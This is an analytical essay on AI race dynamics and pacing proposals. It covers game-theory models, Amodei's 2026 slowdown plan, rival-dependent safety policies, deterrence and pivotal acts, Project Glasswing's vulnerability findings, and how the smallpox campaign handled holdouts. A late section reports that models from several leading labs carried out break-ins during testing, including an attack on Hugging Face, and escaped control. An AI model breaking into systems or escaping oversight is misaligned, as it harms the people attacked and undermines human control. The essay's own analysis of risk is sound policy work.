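In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, models a contest in which every player finishes and each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser technology is stronger, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that harms everybody. If there is no catastrophe, a player with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all the players' x^α. The larger α is, the more an advantage in looseness matters.

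The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player. Suppose α is 2, one player is at level 2 and a stricter one is at level 1. The stricter player wins a fifth of the time. If it moved to level 2, it would win half the time without adding danger, because its rival is already there. Any player stricter than the loosest has this incentive to loosen, so in every stable outcome all players end at the same level. The player who most values winning, relative to avoiding catastrophe, determines which levels are stable.

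Under the plain weakest-link rule, careful players can't make up for a reckless one. In Polborn's model, they also end up copying the reckless player. But a law that prevented this would reduce the reckless player's reason to go further. If both players are at level 3, moving to level 4 raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 64 percent. If a law holds the other player at level 1, the same move raises it only from 90 to 94 percent.

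Polborn finds that two rivals are more dangerous than three or more if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find the opposite, as does Gan, using a model of competing companies. Merging five developers into two could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

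### When companies can hold a safe pace

In both models the players choose once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Their top speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower, steady speed g. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases.

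If only one company slows from top speed to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both slow to g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the danger of racing, which they express as a constant rate of disaster. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, from their illustrations.

| Speed of safety progress | Danger at which only racing is stable | Danger at which racing and pacing are both stable | Danger at which permanent racing is no longer stable |
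|---|---|---|---|
| Half of top speed | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| Nine tenths of top speed | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

In the middle range, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. In an example where the danger is 0.9 and safety moves at half of top speed, two equal companies that start level with safety would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing together and about 0.34 by racing. But a company slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down earns 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing, so it races.

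In this model, a leader that slows down loses its lead, because the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Both companies then hold the safe pace. If the frontier is already far ahead of safety, the leader won't wait even for a cooperative rival, because it would lose too much growth and face too much danger in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but either government might refuse to accept a tie.

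Companies can also hide their progress until they deploy a model. If progress stays hidden for six months and safety advances at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

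Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger because the teams in their model raced only once and could use it only to decide how many precautions to drop. Companies that move repeatedly can also use it to detect a rival that speeds up and to threaten to race in response.

### A lead as a limited stock of time

A leader can use its lead to slow down even if its follower won't. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both normally move at the same speed. If the leader drops to half speed and the follower doesn't slow down, the follower gains half a month every month and catches up after twelve. The leader makes six months' progress in that time, so the frontier is six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

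The delay is the same at any reduced speed. If the leader runs at a fraction v of full speed, then each month the follower closes the gap by 1 − v months and the slowdown delays the frontier by the same amount. When the follower has closed a gap of L months, the total delay is therefore L months.

| Leader's speed | Months until the follower catches up | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 6 |
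| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 75% | 24 | 6 |
| 90% | 60 | 6 |

The leader can choose when to use up its six-month lead, for example by waiting until its models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. Once the lead is gone, it has to move as fast as the follower to avoid falling behind. American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so a six-month lead is realistic.

The delay is longer if the follower depends on the leader. Suppose a share d of the follower's progress comes from the leader's publications and model outputs, and this share slows down as much as the leader does. The gap then closes by (1 − v)(1 − d) months each month, and the total delay becomes L/(1 − d). A six-month lead gives eight months of delay if d is a quarter, 12 if it is a half, and 24 if it is three quarters.

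Nobody has a good estimate of d. *America First*, a Substack post written after a Moonshot release, suggests that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too. Its author bases this on one researcher's rough breakdown of what drives open models' progress, and calls it speculation. The share d would fall as the gap closed, since there would be less left to copy.

The calculation assumes that the leader and the follower can do research equally fast at full speed. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the American leader is faster. He puts American computing power at about nine times China's, and a leading American company's at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. This might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could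 then slow its research to just over half speed without losing ground, and the delay would have no fixed limit.

If American research were much faster, the lead should have been growing steadily, and it hasn't. One explanation is that Chinese developers keep up by copying, in which case an American slowdown would slow them too. The 3.5-to-one ratio between companies also depends on China's computing power staying divided. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic, so a single national project could roughly match one of the American leaders. Parrack lists this pooling among the objections to his argument. He also warns that the American lead is worth little if China can steal the models, and he lists time to improve security as a benefit of pacing.

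### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of AI agents might do. He thought pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he argued that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

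His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

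Anthropic committed only to the first step. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, the Canadian writer Stephen Downes cites the company's earlier view that a pause by one lab would merely "change who the front-runner is".

In the second step, Amodei writes, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead their rivals in authoritarian countries, mainly China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He wants a year or two, but by the calculation above, a six-month lead provides that much only if Chinese developers depend on American ones for between half and three quarters of their progress.

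He therefore wants a longer lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies should build the most advanced AI first, because the political systems where it is built will shape the rules for its use.

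Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would seem long enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Pacing is also supposed to slow down some of the ways to extend the lead, such as using AI to speed up AI research.

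Qian thinks people keep finding new reasons to worry about China even when its models are behind, which she calls a psychological problem. They point to its electricity supply, for example, although a shortage of advanced chips is what holds its developers back. They also point to researchers who have returned from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

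Qian is right that a condition without a number can justify postponing a slowdown forever. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks similar questions about which capabilities the lead covers, by how much and for how long. But Qian goes too far in saying that Epoch AI's index shows China nowhere close to catching up. In September 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot was 4.4 months behind on that index and slightly ahead of Google. A government could meet her objection about the missing number by setting one in advance, such as a twelve-month lead on a stated test, and slowing down whenever the lead exceeded it.

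Chinese responses suggest that measures to extend the lead also make the third step harder to reach. The essay also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling, and Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing rejected the plan. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, said that stoking fear and confrontation would only damage global AI governance. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a response to Chinese competition and wrote that "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

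The same newspaper called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that Chinese regulators for standards and the internet have also warned that AI may escape human control. Export controls may therefore gain months of delay but lose the chance of a much longer one. It is unclear how large that chance is, because nobody has tested whether Beijing would slow down if the controls were lifted.

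Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to Anthropic making the case for limits because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their present position. That is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to set the limits, but a self-interested company can still be right that limits are needed.

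### Developers who want to race

Amodei's plan treats racing as a trap that the companies would like to escape. So does an open letter that employees of the frontier companies published in July 2026 and that Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints. It states that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a shared slowdown. More than 1,300 people signed it, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

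Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI risk at Anthropic, argued in 2025 that this is only part of the problem, because many developers want to race. An agreement gives a developer that would rather not race what it wants. But a developer that expects to win, or thinks the danger is small, would refuse the agreement even if every rival was certain to comply. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it believes the danger is in the range where only racing is stable, and better monitoring wouldn't change its mind.

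Some governments seem to be in this position. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". It is harder to tell whether the companies are. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's proposal, but they gave up nothing by doing so while the government opposed it. If Karnofsky is right, some developers will slow down only when a law forces them to or when they come to see the danger differently.

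### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading companies have made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Since February 2026, the promise has not applied when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework more broadly allows Google's adoption of some precautions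 to depend on what others do. It recommends these precautions to the whole industry because they achieve little if only one company takes them.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival prevents two companies with the same rule from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither can go below the other. But if a third company has no such rule, both could lower their safeguards to just above that company's level, which is close to Polborn's result.

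Anthropic's condition is weakest when its competitors are close behind. In September 2026 its best model was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, so neither company had much of a lead to give up by slowing down. But these clauses only permit a company to carry on; they don't require it to. Anthropic delayed its next model in November even though no policy or law forced it to.

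### Pressures towards caution

Companies also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The clauses about rivals show that companies can also share exceptions.

Laws can raise standards among companies that would never adopt higher standards voluntarily. A company that has already tested a model to sell it in the EU has less reason to skip the tests elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

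An incident that frightens every company may do more to slow them than one company's pause. Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if companies come to believe the danger is greater, they can move from a range where racing is the only stable outcome to one where pacing is possible. An incident can change all the companies' beliefs at once, whereas one company's pause mainly gives the others information about that company.

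Domestic rules could strengthen companies' incentive to agree on safer methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses rules based on each company's assessed level of risk. Agreeing on safer methods would lower every company's assessed risk, so companies would have a reason to do it even if the methods were ten times less efficient. The AI Futures Project warns that such assessments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

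### Whether rivals followed in 2026

The pauses and promises of 2026 are the first real evidence of how rivals respond.

| What one company did | What others did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | Anthropic paused some work after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic promised in September to admit permanent outside evaluators | OpenAI made the same promise, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind supported the wider plan |
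| OpenAI paused again in late September and cancelled a release | Google released four Gemini 4 models in roughly the next seven weeks |
| Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run on 30 November | MiniMax unveiled M4 within days |

Rivals copied the promise about evaluators, which slows a company down only a little. There is no clear case of a company slowing down because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at similar times in the summer, but each was responding to its own models' behaviour. Parrack calls OpenAI's pauses forced, and notes that they, the failed training runs and the cancelled release together set the company back weeks to months. He thinks a steadier pace might have been no slower overall.

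There is also no good evidence that anyone sped up to exploit a rival's pause. Google and MiniMax must have trained their models well before the announcements that preceded their releases. A company that changed its training plans in response to Anthropic's delay would probably not release the resulting model until 2027, and a delay of about two months may be too short for rivals to respond to.

Amodei now proposes principles for legislation instead of relying on rivals to follow voluntarily. As thezvi lists them, the principles in his second essay include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would bind OpenAI and Google whether or not they wanted to race, but not developers in China.

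## Whether the leaders can protect everyone from the rest

Some developers and governments may refuse to slow down whatever the leaders do. The remaining hope is then that more cautious actors can contain them. This hope relies on the best-shot rule, under which one good enough effort protects everybody, and it needs five things to be true:

- Cautious actors together have more powerful AI than incautious ones.
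- The cautious actors' own systems are safe.
- Those systems can stop dangerous ones, or limit the harm they do.
- The cautious actors put them to use in time.
- They are willing to use them this way, and laws and other governments allow it.

These conditions conflict. A developer that waits until it is sure its system is safe may act too late, but if it hurries, it may itself release a dangerous system. Developers also judge their own caution, so several could race ahead at once, each convinced that it is the careful one.

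If each of the five conditions has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. This calculation undervalues partial defences, since halving the damage from an attack is still worth a lot. The odds also depend on what the leaders would actually do. Some people want the leaders to help society withstand attacks, others want states to stop dangerous projects by force, and a few have hoped that the first safe system could end the danger in a single step.

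### Preparing society for dangerous systems

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues ask what society can do once a dangerous capability has spread. They call these responses adaptation and divide them into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance includes detecting intruders and prosecuting terrorists across borders, defence includes repairing flaws in the grid's software, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

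None of this requires cooperation from whoever built the dangerous system. Bernardi and colleagues also expect restrictions on developers to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a frontier model gaining a capability and many people getting it an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that defenders can use this time to prepare, because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Delaying the release of open models lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting a capability before any model has it. She thinks the idea that the newest models can always defend against older ones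 works to some extent in some cases. Many of the preparations she wants, such as teaching power grid operators about new threats, don't use AI.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that automated tools anybody could download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited because they adopted the same tools and had better access to their own systems. The earlier arrival of internet worms was more disruptive, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

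The main difficulty with adaptation is that the leaders can't do most of it themselves. If one laboratory invents a better way to protect hospitals, thousands of hospitals still have to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that building resilience requires many more people to act than restricting AI companies does, and they don't think the American government is good at organising this. Bernardi and colleagues add that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood.

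Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions have a worse weakness, because one breakthrough that makes training cheap could make them ineffective overnight, and a society that had relied on them would have nothing else in place. This reply is strong for attacks that each do limited damage, because people can learn from the early ones, but weaker for a loss of control over AI. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

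In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They think stronger infrastructure and better computer security would also protect people from misaligned systems. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. But they concede that some measures they favour, including making AI widely available to defenders, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

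### Stopping other people's projects

States could instead use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states could carry out this threat today, because frontier data centres are too big to hide, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

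This doesn't fit well with the claim that the leaders can protect everyone. The threat targets whoever is closest to superintelligence, so a state that is behind can use it against the leader. It also works only on projects large enough to find, and nobody can bomb every computer that holds a copy of an open-weight model.

To protect against terrorists and other small groups, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation: tracking advanced chips, securing model weights, and building safeguards into the models. Toner doubts that this can last. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. AI capabilities become cheaper in much the same way, so a permanent ban on a fixed capability would have to grow steadily more intrusive. She thinks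 export controls could reduce the number of enormous computing clusters but couldn't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

The most serious objection to deterrence is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but warns that if AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would have to observe each other's progress reliably, which is harder than the proposal assumes. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

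Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. States that couldn't see what their rivals were doing would be tempted to strike early whether or not anyone had proposed a deterrence regime. The proposal tries to make early strikes less likely through agreed inspections and a sequence of responses that starts with mild ones. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months to years.

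They are probably right that states would do better with shared rules than without them. But their answer doesn't solve Arnold's problem until the inspections exist, and rivals would have to agree to those first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether any state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are only months apart. If none can, states have less reason to risk sabotage. Even supporters don't expect the threat to last forever. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain some years to set up something easier to verify.

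### One decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for a single action that uses the first powerful AI system its makers can control to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His best-known example, which he doesn't offer as a real plan, is using it to destroy the world's supply of AI training chips.

If such an act succeeded, the number of followers would no longer matter. But it requires a system strong enough to overrule every government, and its makers would have to trust that system when they had the least time to test it. If they misjudged it, the act itself could be catastrophic. Other governments also could not tell beforehand whether the act would be benign or a conquest. Hendrycks and Khoja say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and they expect powerful states to treat a rival's sole possession of it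 as a threat to their existence. A project preparing a pivotal act would therefore be an obvious target for sabotage.

A defender of the pivotal act can reply that it has to work only once, whereas every other method has to keep working for as long as anybody can build dangerous AI. A system that performs one narrow task may also be easier to check than one that does everything. This reply is reasonable if one developer is far ahead, but in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index. Yudkowsky himself, in his 2025 book with Soares, argues against anybody building a superintelligence.

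### What early access did for cyber defence

Computer security is the best test so far of whether a lead in AI protects other people. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Twelve companies, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, agreed to take part, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), and about 50 organisations had access at the start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. OpenAI runs a cybersecurity grant programme. Kapoor and Narayanan consider both this programme and Glasswing important but insufficient.

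Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Organisations with their own engineers could act on the results. The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

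Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how many of the reported or published flaws the projects' maintainers had fixed.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Number | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May | All flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
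| 2 November | Published flaws, without duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 217 | 4% |

The figures for all flaws reported by May come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Those for November come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By November Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, and the 217 fixes amount to about 0.6 percent of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

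Human work limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Somebody must check that each flaw is real, write a report and persuade a maintainer to read it. Repairing a serious flaw then takes about two weeks on average. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Anthropic has since offered them a tool to scan their own code and sort the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

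These figures probably make the programme look worse than it is. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the 217 in the public record, so that record omits much of what companies repaired in their own products. VulnCheck found in September that Anthropic updated the record only occasionally and in bulk, and that the entries didn't match Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes. In October The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, so many more than the 37,966 findings that the two totals must not cover the same things. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains that outsiders can't check any of this, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he also rejects the common belief that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

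Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck counts this against Glasswing, but it is weak evidence either way. The flaws may not have mattered much, or defenders may have repaired them before anyone attacked, which was the purpose of the programme.

The bigger worry is that open models may catch up before the flaws are repaired. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months. In November, seven months after April, most of the published flaws were still unrepaired. But AISI warned that Mythos was an unusually large jump, so open models may take longer than usual to match it.

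A fix also has to reach everyone who uses the software. Some software companies have adapted, including Oracle, which moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. But until users install a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage against infrastructure for this reason. The operator of a power station can't restart its control system every time a supplier issues an update.

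Fixing most of a program's flaws can still leave it easy to attack. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders fix half of them, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If they fix 95, the chance is still 67 percent, and it falls to 20 percent only when a single flaw is left. However, many attacks have to get through several layers of protection. If three separate programs each have five flaws left and an attack needs a flaw in each program, it has a 30 percent chance of success.

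### Why biology is harder

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, manufacture and deliver, and the disease keeps spreading in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that attackers also have the advantage in biology. A leader's better AI might design a treatment quickly without speeding up trials, manufacturing or delivery much.

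Suppose an outbreak starts with ten infected people, the number doubles every five days, and a treatment is ready after 100 days. The table shows how many people would be infected by then. The numbers are invented and don't account for immunity or changes in people's behaviour.

| Preparation | People infected when the treatment is ready |
|---|---|
| None | About 10 million |
| Treatment ready 30 days sooner | About 160,000 |
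| Masks and other measures make the number double every ten days instead | About 10,000 |
| Both | About 1,300 |

The 30 days could come from spotting the outbreak earlier or developing the treatment faster. Toner's suggestions include disease monitoring, drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase production, and stockpiles of protective equipment. She says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these as a sketch. In this example, slowing the spread helps more than a faster treatment does, and stockpiled equipment can start slowing the spread on the first day.

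Preventing the attack would be better still. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that information isn't enough to make a biological weapon, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. Screening also helps against attackers who don't use AI, but it follows the weakest-link rule, since an attacker can order from any supplier that doesn't screen. The leaders could write the screening software and give it away, but they would still need every supplier to use it.

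Toner thinks the buffer for known pathogens has already begun. When OpenAI released Deep Research, it said its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she thought this forecast was clear enough to justify starting to prepare.

### Who can act, and whom they protect

The leaders may have a working defence but not be free to use it. A company can repair its own software or offer to help with other people's, but it can't lawfully sabotage a foreign laboratory, so deterrence is a job for governments. Governments can also prevent companies from helping. For example, any foreign organisation that had built its defences around Claude Fable 5 would have lost them under the American export order of June 2026. Governments don't always want software flaws repaired, because intelligence agencies use some of them to spy on other countries.

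About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June. Their repairs to common software benefit everyone who installs them, including people in countries with no AI industry. But Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among places that are poorly defended now. These often run old or specialised software that nobody at a large technology company will check. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for such institutions as well, and rewards for experts who find flaws outside the technology industry's own products.

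### When the leaders' own systems were the danger

All these defences assume that the leaders' systems are on the defenders' side. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta carried out break-ins, including the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that this assumption doesn't always hold.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and people noticed and stopped them, so they are examples of successful correction. But they weaken the case for expecting the leaders to protect everyone else. At least three of the four companies had published safety policies two or more years earlier, and their systems still escaped control. This suggests that a company can be cautious by the industry's standards and still have unsafe systems.

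The incidents at the leading developers don't establish that the leaders are more dangerous than their followers. The leaders test their models heavily and have disclosed some embarrassing results, so a follower that tests or discloses less would appear to have a better record. The leaders also have the most capable models, and a weaker model might have tried the same thing and failed. The incidents therefore can't show how the followers will behave when they reach the same level. If the cause was something common to current training methods, the followers will probably have similar incidents, with fewer people watching.

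The leaders' failures are also the hardest to contain. If a follower's system goes wrong, somebody with a stronger one may be able to stop it. Nobody has a stronger system to use against the strongest one, although another leader may have one nearly as good. In the invented example with five leaders and twenty followers, perfectly containing the followers still left a 9.6 percent risk from the leaders.

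Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack shows that a defender doesn't always need the strongest model. Hugging Face was investigating after the fact, which is much easier than stopping a system that is still spreading. But the case suggests that a defender's knowledge of its own network can partly make up for a weaker model.

Building better defences may also create some of this danger. A developer that wants a model to find flaws for defenders has to test how well it finds and exploits them, and most of the break-ins happened during testing. Companies can reduce the risk by sealing off their tests properly, but this takes time, and a company worried about losing its lead may not want to spend it.

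### Defenders with a handicap

If safe systems perform worse than dangerous ones, a handicap Carlsmith describes, the leaders would lose some of the head start that the best-shot argument depends on.

Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, which gives a rough limit on how much capability the leaders could give up for safety and still stay ahead. If making a closed model safe shortened the tasks it could complete by 43 percent, it would be no better than an open model used without the same precautions. A smaller loss would still shorten the leaders' time ahead.

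Defenders could compensate by running more copies of their systems, since the leading American companies have far more computing power than the developers trailing them. Extra copies help with searching through millions of lines of code, but they help less when success depends on one difficult step that no copy can manage.

A model's refusals can hinder defenders in the same way, as Hugging Face's staff found. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic expanded access to models with reduced safeguards for vetted security teams in October. This makes defenders more effective, but an attacker could gain access through any of those teams. If 200 organisations had such access, and each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker use it, there would be an 87 percent chance each year that at least one did. Anthropic could close a misused account once it noticed the misuse,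 but it couldn't shut off a stolen copy of the weights.

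## How earlier global regimes handled holdouts

If the leaders can't reliably contain everyone else, somebody has to deal with the holdouts, meaning states or producers that stay outside a regime, or join it and don't comply. Governments have faced this problem before with a disease, a pollutant and two kinds of weapon. Some regimes easily survived their holdouts, but others couldn't succeed until the last one cooperated.

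### Smallpox

In 1967 smallpox still killed an estimated 1.5 to 2 million people. Travellers could carry it from any infected country to any other, so no country could safely stop vaccinating until all were free of it. Eradication therefore followed Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution determines the outcome for everyone.

The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign against smallpox in 1958, and the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved it a year later. Progress was slow for the next seven years. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of a history of the campaign, the assembly provided no special funds, and WHO had at most six medical officers working on smallpox. In 1966 the assembly narrowly agreed to spend $2.4 million a year on an intensified programme. The programme began on 1 January 1967 and aimed to finish within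 ten years. Smallpox was then spreading in 31 countries and territories with more than a billion inhabitants.

The smallpox programme relied mainly on mass vaccination at first. According to Healio (2013), the American doctor William Foege and local staff in eastern Nigeria found in the programme's early months that smallpox was much less contagious than many people believed, and that limited measures could stop an outbreak quickly. This led to surveillance and ring vaccination, in which health workers search for cases, isolate each patient, and vaccinate the patient's contacts and neighbours so that the virus has nobody left to infect. Most countries combined this with mass vaccination. Of 21 countries in western and central Africa, 17 were free of smallpox within two years.

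By September 1973, only Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia still had smallpox. India sent more than 120,000 health workers to each village, and later to each house, to show people a picture of a smallpox patient and offer a reward. After the first search, supervisors reported that their staff had covered 90 percent of villages. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, separate teams checked and found that the staff had covered less than half. From then on, independent teams checked a sample of villages after every search, and staff repeated any search that had missed more than 15 percent.

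Governments also hid cases. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* names Iran, Iraq and Somalia. Somalia's concealment was the most damaging. According to *Somalia and Djibouti*, another chapter of the same history, Ethiopia had what looked like the world's last case in August 1976, and WHO began planning an announcement. Somali health staff already knew of cases in their own country but hoped to contain them quietly, so that Somalia wouldn't be known as the last infected country. Officially, hospitals admitted 34 smallpox patients that year, but an unofficial register listed more than 500.

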